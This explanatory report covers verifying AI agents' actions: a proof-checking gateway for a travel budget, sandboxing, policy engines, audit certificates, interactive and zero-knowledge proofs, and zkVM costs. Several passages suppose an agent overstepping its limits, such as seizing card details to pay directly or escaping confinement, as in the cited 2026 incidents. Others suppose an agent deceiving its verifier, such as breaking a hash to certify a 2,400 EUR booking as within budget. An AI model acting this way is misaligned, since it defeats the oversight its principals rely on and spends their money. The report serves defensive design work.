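| Isolation | The agent acts only through the Airlock | The agent has no card details and no other way to pay |

None of them requires the agent to be honest or competent, so the parties can assess the system once and then use it with any agent.

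Some of these assumptions depend on outside companies. For payments, the Airlock records the maximum amount first and only then asks the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit. For each instruction, this gives:

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount recorded

Adding up all the instructions shows that total charges cannot exceed the recorded total, which the constraint keeps at or below 2,000 EUR. The order matters because a hotel may charge the account before the receipt arrives. If the Airlock waited for receipts, it could approve new bookings while old charges were still on their way. The left-hand inequality depends on the provider, and no proof about the agent's request can enforce it. A provider that lets merchants exceed a limit by 5 per cent would violate the inequality unless the Airlock also recorded the extra 5 per cent.

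The theorems rule out forbidden outcomes, but they don't guarantee that the family gets a holiday. After the bookings for 900 and 1,100 EUR, both made with valid proofs, the agent has spent the whole budget on two nights and has nothing left for the third. When the deadline comes, the Airlock refunds the 300 EUR escrow, but the family may still owe 2,000 EUR for two nights it can't use. A clause that set money aside for the missing nights would prevent this, but someone would have to think of including it.

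Ciliberto and colleagues provide a repository of formal definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4. It links them to the corresponding results in the paper and states the assumptions behind each result. The proofs are good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a payment provider respects its limits. The repository also documents the software, but the theorems assume that the running Airlock follows its published algorithm.

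The paper reports no trial with real agents, and the proofs in its sample session are schematic, so it is unclear how often an agent would find the proofs it needs or how much work that would take. This is mostly uncertain for richer contracts, since Lean's existing automation can handle routine arithmetic like that of the two bookings. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring how often agents complete useful tasks, as well as violations and rejected calls, because a system that rejected every call would never break a contract.

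### Why the agent still needs a sandbox

Suppose the record shows 900 EUR spent, and the agent then gets hold of the card details and pays a hotel another 1,500 EUR directly. The family has now spent 2,400 EUR, even though every call through the Airlock had a valid proof.

According to Ciliberto and colleagues, fidelity fails if the state still shows 900 EUR, because the state no longer describes the world. If the state changes to 2,400 EUR, the change must happen while some tool or control step is running, and coverage fails if the model of that operation omits the change.

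Adding the change to the model doesn't help much, because the model then allows an outcome that breaks the constraint, and the agent can't prove that the call is safe. If the agent could make a direct payment during any call, it could never prove any call safe. The control step would fail its own requirement for the same reason.

The usual remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network connection except perhaps to the company that hosts the agent's model. That company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, so a family that objects could require the model to run on a machine under the contract's own access controls.

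This kind of certificate therefore adds to confinement but can't replace it. It simplifies the sandbox's job, because the sandbox no longer has to distinguish a good payment from a bad one and only has to close every route except the approved tools. But confinement failed at roughly this simpler job in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Custody offers some protection even if the sandbox leaks. An agent that reaches the internet without the passport or the card details can't disclose the passport, and it can't spend the family's money as long as the payment provider requires proper credentials. An escape that reached the Airlock's own memory would be far worse. The theorems don't require strict isolation. The agent may keep direct access to a service if the tool models cover everything any agent could do with it and none of those effects breaks the required protections.

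### Why not let a policy engine decide?

A *policy engine* is a program that allows or blocks each call by applying prewritten rules, without requiring a proof from the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of FORGE, a 2026 system that applies logical rules to the history of an agent's actions.

One rule for the travel budget could cap each of the three nights at 600 EUR. This would keep the total to at most 1,800 EUR, but it would reject a first night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500 EUR, even though the total of 1,900 EUR is within the budget. With the Airlock, the agent can prove that each of these three bookings is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues show more generally that, given the same tool models and view, any rule that allows only safe calls allows only calls whose obligation is true, so no such rule can be more permissive than the obligation itself.

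The comparison somewhat understates what policy engines can do, because their rules don't have to be so crude. An engine that keeps the running total could allow a booking exactly when the new total is at most 2,000 EUR and the hotel's rating is at least 7. For bookings under this contract, that rule is equivalent to the obligation, so the engine would make the same decisions without any proofs. The Airlock's remaining advantage is that it derives the obligation from the contract and the tool models. With an engine, somebody has to work out the right rule and show that it is safe.

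The case for requiring proofs is stronger when no program can decide the condition in general. For example, a contract might let the agent run a script on the family's records if the script finishes and leaves the records unchanged. No policy engine can decide this correctly for every script. But the agent can write a script whose behaviour is easy to prove, much as a programmer in Necula and Lee's scheme can add a test that makes a program easier to certify.

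The drawback of this freedom is that a safe call doesn't run if the agent can't find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest supplying tools together with reusable intermediate results, such as a bound on what a payment can cost. The two approaches also combine well. If somebody proves once that a policy engine's rule is safe, the agent can turn that result into a proof for any call the rule allows.

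### Certificates that record permission

Two other designs from 2026 use "proof" in a looser sense, closer to what an auditor would call evidence.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) addresses companies whose agents run on many platforms, where the same act of publishing data might appear as a typed command on one and a tool call on another. Wang's certificate is a standard record of the action, including who requested it, under what authority, who approved it and what happened. The system builds this record at five checkpoints, starting with a policy check before the action and ending with its outcome. The record can include whether the agent used a company or personal account and whether the destination was public. The system also creates records for blocked actions.

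On some platforms, the system receives evidence only after the action has happened. Wang labels these cases "observe-only" so that readers don't assume the system could have blocked the action. Even where the system can block an action beforehand, the certificate includes no proof derived from a model of what the action might do. A certificate for the 1,101 EUR booking could therefore accurately show that an authorised manager approved the payment, even though it broke the budget.

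Wang tested the system on 96 cases, and it chose the expected response, such as allowing an action or asking for approval, every time. A set of fixed rules did so in 58.3% of cases and a simple scoring method in 37.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the 96 cases are 24 scenarios repeated on four kinds of platform, and the scenarios and decision thresholds are not public, so outsiders can't tell how closely the system's rules were tailored to the test. Wang also cautions that a perfect score doesn't mean the problem is solved. On average, the records contained only about half of the evidence the platforms should have provided, partly because the test deliberately included platforms that provide little.

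*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) focuses on making the record hard to falsify. In its design, a gateway allows or denies each action and signs its decision. A separate component carries out the allowed actions, and only that component holds the credentials needed to change anything. A recorder signs each event and links it to the previous one with a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, so that changing one event breaks the chain. A validator then checks, among other things, that every recorded effect had permission and that no effect followed a denial. The system issues a certificate only for a history that passes, and can require that certificate before the next step of a task.

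Rhodes and Kang argue that a false history can pass only if somebody forges a signature, finds two pieces of data with the same hash, or exploits a failure in the surrounding system, such as an effect that never enters the record. Better cryptography doesn't make unrecorded effects less likely, so their design relies on keeping the credentials in one place, as the Airlock does with the card details. Their prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. It rejected every falsified history in 10,000 trials of each of two attacks, but they point out that the design guarantees this result unless an attacker breaks the cryptography.

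The gateway in this design is a policy engine, and the value of a certificate depends on the gateway's policy. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract that authorises harmful actions produces valid certificates for them. If the policy checked hotel ratings but not the running total, the family could receive a valid certificate for the 1,101 EUR booking. The certificate would help in a later dispute about who allowed the booking, but the family would have to examine the policy to know beforehand that the trip would stay within budget.

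## Interactive proofs: checking a stronger agent by questioning it

With the certificates described so far, the prover writes a proof and the verifier reads it without asking questions. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions, chosen partly at random, and uses the replies to decide whether to accept the claim. This lets a small program check some claims that have no known short proof, even when the prover has far more computing power and a strong incentive to lie.

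*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) compares ordinary proofs to those written in a book and interactive proofs to those a lecturer explains in class. The lecturer only has to answer the questions that come up, while a written proof has to cover every possible question in advance.

In their definition, the prover and the verifier both know the claim and take turns sending messages. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins, but its running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the claim, for example with its square or cube. Modern versions of the definition use two numbers, a completeness error c and a soundness error s:

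- If the claim is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − c when it talks to the honest prover.
- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever prover it talks to.

The 1985 definition requires both errors to become very small as claims get longer. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, require only that the two errors, c and s, add up to less than 1, because repetition can shrink them. If both errors are one in three, a majority vote over 101 independent runs reduces each to about 3 in 10,000.

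These probabilities come from the coin tosses and don't depend on how often provers lie. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works, as long as its own coin tosses are random. The definition also requires nothing of the prover when the claim is false. So a rejection means that this prover failed to convince the verifier, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false.

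### Proving that two graphs are different

A graph here is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same, or isomorphic, if renumbering the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by writing down the renumbering. Showing that they are different is harder, because 100 points can be renumbered in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways, and for graphs in general nobody knows a short written proof that none of them works.

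Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof that works like a blind taste test:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the shuffled copy came from.
4. The verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

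Suppose the first graph is a ring of six points and the second is two separate triangles. The verifier flips a coin, picks the ring, and sends a shuffled copy with the lines 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1. The prover follows the lines from point 1 and returns there only after visiting all six points, so it correctly answers "the ring". If the verifier had picked the triangles, the prover would have returned to its starting point after three steps. For larger graphs, the prover might need an enormous amount of computation to identify the graph, but the verifier only has to check whether the answer matches the graph it picked.

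Now suppose both graphs are rings of six with different numbering, and the prover falsely claims they differ in structure. A random shuffle of either one is equally likely to produce any given numbering, so the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin. The prover can only guess, so it passes each round with probability 1/2 and passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The verifier can send all 20 shuffled copies at once, so the proof takes only two messages.

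The guarantee depends on the prover being unable to predict the coin, because a prover that could predict it would pass without examining the graphs. More generally, if the verifier had no randomness, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary proof. Goldreich and colleagues also note that some soundness error is unavoidable, because a system that never accepts a false claim can prove only what short written proofs can.

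In this protocol the coin must also stay secret until the prover has answered. Other protocols let the prover see each toss as soon as the verifier makes it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) reports later work by Goldwasser and Sipser showing that verifiers with public coins can check the same claims as verifiers with secret ones, though they may need a different protocol.

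### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check is a public-coin protocol for checking the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs. A tiny example shows every step. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The polynomial is:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ + 3·x₂

The prover claims that the values of g add up to 10 when each variable runs over 0 and 1. This is true, because the four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6. The verifier could add up four values itself, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values. The protocol removes one variable at a time.

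1. The prover leaves x₁ open as X and sums over x₂ only. It sends the result, 4X + 3.
2. The verifier checks that this gives the claimed total. At X = 0 it is 3 and at X = 1 it is 7, which add up to 10.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it. Since 4·5 + 3 = 23, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
4. The prover leaves x₂ open and sends g(5, X), which is 5 + 13X.
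5. The verifier checks that 5 + 18 = 23, then picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 5 + 13·7 = 96.
6. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 70 + 21 = 96 for itself. The values match, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 11 instead. It can't send the true line, 4X + 3, because that adds up to 10. It has to send a different line, such as 5X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 8. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, and these two agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier will accept the false claim. If it picks 5, the prover's line gives 28 where the true value is 23, so the prover has another false claim to defend.

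The prover might next send 5 + 18X, whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 28 as required. It agrees with the true line, 5 + 13X, only at X = 0. At the challenge 7 it gives 131, which is 30 modulo 101. The verifier calculates 96 and rejects.

The prover therefore has two chances to get lucky, each with probability at most 1/101, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound as the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by the number of possible challenges. A large enough modulus makes the error probability as small as the verifier wants.

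The verifier must reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could claim 11 and send 4X + 4 − X¹⁰⁰, which adds up to 11 but agrees with the true line at every value except 0, so the verifier would miss the false claim for 100 of the 101 possible challenges. The prover must also send each polynomial before it knows the next challenge. If it knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 60X + 26, which adds up to 11 modulo 101 and gives the true value, 23, at X = 5. The prover could then answer the rest honestly, and the verifier would accept.

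Many claims about programs reduce to a sum like this. Suppose a booking program has 30 yes-or-no settings, and the agency claims that no combination of them breaks the family's budget. The two sides write a polynomial that equals 1 for every combination that breaks the budget and 0 for every other. Multiplication can stand for "and", and 1 − x for "not x". With a modulus larger than 2³⁰, the claim is true exactly when the sum over all combinations is 0. The verifier needs 30 short rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, instead of testing more than a billion combinations. If the degree in each variable is at most 10 and the modulus is close to 2⁶¹, the chance of accepting a false claim is less than one in 10¹⁵.

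### How much interaction adds

Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Shamir's protocol translates the claim into arithmetic and then uses a more elaborate form of sum-check.

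PSPACE includes questions about who can win certain board games. A claim that the first player can win whatever the opponent does is hard to prove in writing because the proof may need a reply to every possible line of play. One way to test the claim is to play against a perfect opponent, who would find any flaw in the strategy. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *IP = PSPACE*, call Shamir's result surprising because a verifier that merely tosses coins is as powerful as a clever opponent. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems with short written proofs, although nobody has proved it.

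Verifiers can check even more claims if they can question several provers separately. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but under the definition in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), each prover's replies can depend only on the claim and its own conversation with the verifier. The verifier can then ask one prover a question that tests another's answer. Two such provers are as useful as a single prover with no memory, which cannot adjust its answers to fit what it said earlier. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, using two provers extends the class of checkable claims from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs may be exponentially long.

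Using more than one prover adds no power if the provers can communicate during questioning. A family that questioned two copies of the agency's agent would need to know that the copies could not communicate, even though the agency runs both.

### Keeping the prover's work practical

Shamir's theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which no real agent has. Even for fairly simple computations, the honest provers in early protocols needed more than polynomial time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed what researchers now call doubly efficient proofs in *Delegating Computation* (2017), whose results first appeared in 2008. In these proofs, the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the original computation, and the verifier does much less work than the computation would take.

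Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers. The verifier starts with the claimed output. At each layer, a version of sum-check turns a claim about that layer's values into a claim about the layer before it. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier can check directly.

Suppose the agency's computer compares the prices of a billion combinations of hotels and trains and claims to have found the cheapest. Finding the lowest of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds of pairwise comparisons, each a few circuit layers deep. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers and the length of the price list, but only very slowly with the number of combinations, so the family might be able to check the claim on a phone. If the computation instead took a billion steps, each depending on the one before, the circuit would have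 at least a billion layers and the protocol would save the verifier no work. The circuit's structure must also be regular enough for the verifier to work from a short description of it.

Sum-check requires exact arithmetic, but neural networks usually run on rounded numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) presents a version that tolerates small errors. It protects the verifier best when the gap between the prover's false claim and the true value is large relative to the error the verifier allows.

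An efficient protocol still requires a prover that can follow it. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as provers in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, giving them tools and 100 true claims to prove. Forty of the claims required several rounds of conversation, including some claims that graphs were different. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol proved an average of 21 of the 40, and GPT-5.6 Terra proved 9.3. Mistakes in handling the protocol or tools played a part in 44% of Sol's failures and 58% of Terra's. In some cases, the models found the right method but still failed.

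These scores are weak evidence of how often agents could prove everyday claims, because Shu and colleagues kept only cases that at least one weaker model had failed. They also chose cases that Sol could finish within ten minutes when it had the solution, whereas the tested models had to find the solution themselves. But the results do show that an imperfect prover gets fewer true claims accepted without weakening the protection against false claims, which depends only on the verifier.

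### When the prover is the stronger agent

Most ways of checking an expert get less reliable as the gap in ability grows, because a cleverer liar can construct a more convincing argument. In an interactive proof, however, the limit on the probability of accepting a false claim is the same no matter how capable the prover is. For example, a prover that substitutes a false line for the correct one can pass only if the verifier's random challenge lands where the two lines cross, and two different lines cross at most once. The verifier can therefore rely on an agent it can't understand, provided that the claim is formal, the challenges are unpredictable, and the verifier carries out every check correctly.

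A language model acting as the verifier may not meet the second condition. *Trust but Verify* warns that such a verifier can reject good arguments and accept flawed ones when it is near the limits of its competence.

The need for a formal claim rules out using sum-check on computations that consult something outside themselves, such as a person's judgement or the web, a case considered in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). Sum-check works by following a computation's internal steps, and a human opinion has no such steps. In general, the verifier would have to repeat every consultation, because the result might depend on any one of them.

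Chen and colleagues show that the verifier can spot-check when the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the outside answers changed. If changing any 1% of the answers would not change the result, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 consultations, even if the full computation used many thousands. That protocol protects only against provers with realistic computing power. Others protect against provers with unlimited computing power, but can require more consultations when later questions depend on earlier answers.

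Robustness is a reasonable assumption for a verdict based on many overlapping opinions, such as whether reviewers generally like a hotel, but it fails for many safety conditions. Suppose a person must judge whether any of 10,000 messages discloses the passport. A single message can decide the result, and a random check of 100 would miss that message 99% of the time. Conditions like this need either a formal rule, such as the list of permitted recipients in the travel contract, or a check on every message.

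### What the verifier learns from the answers

In the graph protocol, an honest verifier already knows every correct answer because it tossed the coins, so it learns only that the graphs are different. But a verifier that breaks the rules could send a graph that somebody else had shuffled and learn from the reply which of the two it matched. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same weakness in a protocol about square numbers in modular arithmetic, where the verifier could send the number 42 and learn something that it might not be able to calculate alone. Preventing this requires a zero-knowledge protocol, whose messages the verifier could have simulated without the prover.

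Sum-check saves the verifier work, but on its own it reveals more of the prover's data, even to an honest verifier. From the message 4X + 3, the verifier learns that the two inputs with x₁ = 0 contribute 3 to the total and the two with x₁ = 1 contribute 7. If the four values were the agency's prices for four services, the family would learn how much the first two cost together. The verifier also needs the value of g(5, 7) at the end, so it must have either the polynomial or a trustworthy way to obtain that value.

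A record of the conversation is also poor evidence for anyone else. The family could produce a perfect transcript of the graph protocol without the prover by tossing the coins, shuffling the graphs and filling in the right answers. It could also forge a sum-check transcript for the false total of 11 by choosing the challenge 5 first and then writing down 60X + 26. A judge who read either transcript later could not tell whether the questions came before the answers. To put a proof in a shared log, the two sides need a non-interactive version, in which a public calculation generates the challenges from the prover's messages.

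## Zero-knowledge and succinct proofs: convincing without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else that the verifier could not have computed alone. A succinct proof is short and quick to check, even if the computation behind it was long. A proof can have either property without the other. The travel agency wants a zero-knowledge proof to protect its negotiated prices, and the family wants a succinct one so that it can check a booking on a phone.

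### Defining "learns nothing else"

Nobody could list everything that a verifier might learn from a conversation and rule out each item. The standard definition instead compares the conversation with one that the verifier could have made up. Goldreich and colleagues call a proof zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier V, there is an efficient program, the *simulator*, that receives only the claim x and, whenever x is true, satisfies:

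output of the simulator on x ≈ everything V sees while talking to the prover about x

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. If the family could work out a room's price from the real conversation, it could also do so from a simulated one, which it can produce without the agency. So the real conversation didn't reveal the price.

The definition of zero knowledge covers every efficient verifier, including those that break the rules. The protocol for showing that two graphs are different doesn't meet it, because a verifier can send a graph that somebody else shuffled and learn which original it came from. Goldreich and colleagues fix this by making the verifier first show that it knows how to produce its shuffled graph from one of the two originals. A verifier that can do this already knows which original it used, so it learns nothing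 from the prover's answer.

Hammond and Adam-Day treat completeness and soundness as properties of the verifier, and zero-knowledge as a property of the prover. The verifier must reject false claims from any dishonest prover with high probability, and an honest prover must reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, even to a dishonest verifier.

### A timetable that nobody else sees

Suppose the agency runs seven tours and transfers in a day, each in the morning, afternoon or evening. Ten pairs need the same driver or vehicle, so the two in each pair must go in different slots. The family knows which pairs these are and wants proof that the agency has a workable timetable. The agency won't show the timetable, because it would reveal other customers' movements.

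Mathematicians call this problem graph 3-colouring. The tasks are points, the clashes are lines between them, and the slots are three colours. Goldreich and colleagues first describe their protocol with locked boxes:

1. The agency relabels the slots at random, for example morning as 2, afternoon as 3 and evening as 1. It locks each task's label in a box marked with the task's name, and hands over all seven boxes.
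2. The family picks one of the ten clashing pairs at random.
3. The agency hands over the keys to those two boxes.
4. The family opens them, and rejects unless they contain two different labels from 1 to 3.

They repeat this with new boxes and a new relabelling each time.

If no workable timetable exists, at least one pair must fail the check, whatever the agency puts in the boxes. The family picks a failing pair with probability at least 1/10 in each round, so a cheating agency passes all 100 rounds with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With m clashes and m² rounds, this probability is at most e⁻ᵐ.

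An honest agency reveals nothing about the timetable. Three slots can be relabelled in six ways, and for any two tasks in different slots, each way gives a different one of the six possible pairs of unequal labels. The family therefore sees a random pair of different labels, whichever timetable the agency has. The agency must relabel the slots afresh each round, because otherwise the family could open one pair after another and piece the timetable together.

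The simulator has no timetable. It guesses which pair the verifier will pick, puts two different random labels in those boxes and fills the rest with zeros. Then it runs the verifier's program. If the program picks a different pair, the simulator resets it and tries again, which takes about ten attempts per round. A cheating agency can't do this because a real family would remember the failed round.

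### From timetables to other claims

This protocol is useful for more than timetables. Goldreich and colleagues proved that if secure encryption exists, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the claims with a short witness that a program can check quickly, such as the solution to a Sudoku or a list of bookings that fits a budget. Goldreich's *Zero-Knowledge and Secure Computation* states the encryption assumption as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

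The proof uses a standard translation to turn any such claim into a 3-colouring problem, which has a solution exactly when the claim is true. The translation also turns the witness into a colouring, so the agency needs only its records and an ordinary computer. The prover in Shamir's theorem, by contrast, may need unlimited computing power. Later researchers extended the result to every claim that has an interactive proof.

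### Replacing the boxes and the questions

Software replaces each locked box with a *commitment*, a short value that fixes data while keeping it hidden. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The agency draws a long random number r, hashes the label together with r, and sends the result. To open the box, the agency reveals the label and r, and the family recomputes the hash to check that it matches. If the agency hashed the label alone, the family could hash all three possible labels and see which one matched.

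A commitment has to hide the label from the family and bind the agency to it, but no scheme can do both against unlimited computing power. If the commitment hides the label perfectly, it fits 1, 2 and 3 equally well, so an agency with unlimited computing power could open it as any of them. If it can be opened as only one label, a family with that much power could work out which. Goldreich and colleagues used commitments that can be opened as only one label, so their protocol binds every agency but keeps the timetable secret only from a family with realistic computing power.

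A hundred rounds of messages are slow, but sending all the boxes together complicates the zero-knowledge guarantee, because the simulator would have to guess all 100 questions correctly at once, with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Goldreich and colleagues suggest having the verifier commit to its questions before it sees any boxes.

The Fiat–Shamir method, named after the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, removes the need for the verifier to ask questions. The agency prepares the commitments for every round in advance and hashes them together with the claim. The hash determines which pair the agency must open in each round. Changing any commitment changes the questions unpredictably, so the agency can't fit its commitments to questions it already knows. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the proof can go into a shared log, unlike the transcript of a conversation with a verifier.

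However, the agency can now cheat in private. It can prepare a false set of boxes, compute the questions, and start again if they would expose it. In a live conversation, the family could stop after the first failure. Each attempt has a 0.00003 chance of escaping detection, so the agency would succeed after about 38,000 attempts on average, which a laptop could easily run. To bring that chance below 1/2¹²⁸, the agency would have to prepare 843 rounds instead of 100.

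Goldreich and colleagues report that a single-message zero-knowledge proof is possible only for claims that the verifier could have settled alone with a fast randomised program. Fiat–Shamir avoids this limit because its usual security analysis treats the hash function as a public source of random answers and lets the simulator choose some of those answers. Real hash functions only approximate such a source.

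### Short proofs of long computations

The 843 rounds need 5,901 commitments of 32 bytes each, or about 189 kilobytes, to hide a timetable that would fit in 14 bits. Succinct proofs scale far better.

One widely used design starts with a table that records every step of the computation. The prover extends the table with polynomials so that a single wrong step causes failures in a large fraction of the extended data. The verifier can then catch the error by checking a modest number of random places. Without this extension, the same sampling would probably miss a single error, such as one bad message among 10,000.

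To commit to the extended data, the prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single 32-byte value remains. With a million entries, the prover can open any one by supplying the entry and 20 hashes (640 bytes). Fiat–Shamir then selects which entries to open. Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* concluded more generally that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness.

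Cryptographers call the common non-interactive kind a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Of knowledge" means the prover must have a witness. Suppose the family's policy requires the hotel's digital signature on each price. In most signature schemes, a valid signature exists as a number for every possible price, even one the hotel never offered. Proving that a signature exists would therefore be worthless, so the agency has to prove that it holds the signature.

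### Arguments and very capable provers

In the technical sense, an *argument* is sound only against provers with limited computing power, while a *proof* is sound against every prover. Thaler explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022) that convincing arguments for false claims may exist, but finding one must take exorbitant computing power. The hash-based design above is an argument because many different tables share the same 32-byte value, and the verifier relies on the prover being unable to find two of them.

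Sum-check protects the family however capable the agency's agent is, while an argument protects them only if the agent can't break the hash function. An agent that could break it could certify a 2,400 EUR booking as within the 2,000 EUR budget.

Raw computing power is unlikely to be enough. With 128-bit security, the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take around 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A mathematical shortcut is the more realistic danger, and a very capable agent might find one that the system's designers missed.

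Human researchers have already weakened some of these guarantees. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproves several conjectures about the error-correcting codes behind many modern SNARKs. Kadianakis (2025) warns in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. An attacker running a billion billion steps a second would then need about two weeks instead of about 40,000 years.

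AI systems now contribute to this kind of mathematics. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that AI refuted a well-known conjecture about when a function can be reversed. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, set up a challenge in which participants run their own AI models to narrow the gap between conjectured and proven security.

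Kadianakis recommends relying only on security that follows from a mathematical proof, and set proof-system developers a target of 128 bits of such security by the end of 2026. This is the right response to disproved conjectures, but the mathematical proof still assumes that the hash function is strong. Avoiding that assumption would require an interactive proof in the strict sense and giving up the short, reusable certificate.

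### Proving that an ordinary program ran

Translating a policy into polynomials by hand is complex and error-prone, as *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) points out. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, handles the translation for ordinary programs. The security company zkSecurity traces the first practical design to a 2013 paper by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza, who invented a simple processor for the purpose. Today a developer can write the program in a common language such as Rust and compile it for RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions.

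The zkVM runs the compiled program and records every step. It then proves that each step follows from the previous one under the processor's rules. For long runs, it can prove the steps in batches. *zkStruDul* (2025) describes a recursive version in which each new proof also shows that all earlier proofs are valid, so the verifier checks only the last proof.

For the travel contract, the two sides could agree on a small checking program. It would take the proposed booking as public input and the agency's records as private input, check the hotels' signatures on the prices, add up the commitments and return "within budget". The family would need to know what this program does, but would never run it or see the records. The agency's booking program could stay private too.

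The certificate proves only that some private input produces the result "within budget", so without the signatures, the agency could feed the program invented prices and still obtain a valid certificate.

Despite their name, most zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) produce succinct proofs that are not zero-knowledge unless someone wraps them in a second proof, which takes considerable computation, according to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*. Jolt, a16z crypto's own zkVM, now has zero-knowledge built in, which added about 3 kilobytes to each proof and barely increased proving time. An agency that wants to keep its prices secret should check that a zkVM's proofs are zero-knowledge before choosing it.

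### What it costs

The best-known benchmark is Ethereum, whose developers want a proof for every block of transactions, with a new block due every 12 seconds. Kadianakis reported in December 2025 that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and that the cost had fallen 45-fold.

The zkVM OpenVM 2.0 Beta is faster still. Yi Sun (2026), in *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*, reports that it proved 7,200 blocks in an average of 4.7 seconds each on 16 high-end graphics processors, and 99% of them within 7.9 seconds. The proofs were under 300 kilobytes, with 100 bits of provable security. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* gives similar results for another zkVM, which proved 99.7% of blocks in under 12 seconds. Both sets of figures come from the developers, who have tuned their systems for this task.

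Proving that a program ran correctly is still much slower than running it normally. On one graphics processor, OpenVM proves a standard benchmark at about 19 million processor cycles a second, while a single core of an ordinary computer executes billions. Checking a few signatures and adding up some bookings might take a few million cycles, so a certificate for the family's budget would probably take seconds to produce. Larger programs can take much longer. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) tested 58 programs on the zkVM RISC Zero without compiler optimisation. They took 0.04 to 158 seconds to execute and 0.5 to 2,071 seconds to prove.

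Checking a proof usually takes little computing time. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) used RISC Zero to certify carbon-footprint calculations based on confidential company data. Checking took 0.04 seconds for a process with one activity and 0.73 seconds for a combined proof of 30 activities.

But a zkVM doesn't guarantee a small proof or a fast check. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) used one to prove that a compiler had correctly translated C files. The proofs ranged from 0.2 to 114 megabytes, and checking them took between 48 and 69 seconds, even for a 140-byte file. That may be acceptable for software that thousands of people will install, but it would be inconvenient for a hotel booking.

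### What still leaks

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness, but the family still learns that the claim is true, and a series of claims can reveal a secret that no single proof would. Suppose the agency's commission on a room is a whole number of euros from 0 to 127. The family first asks for proof that the commission is at most 63 EUR, then keeps halving the remaining range. If the agency certifies every true claim, the family can find the exact commission in seven requests.

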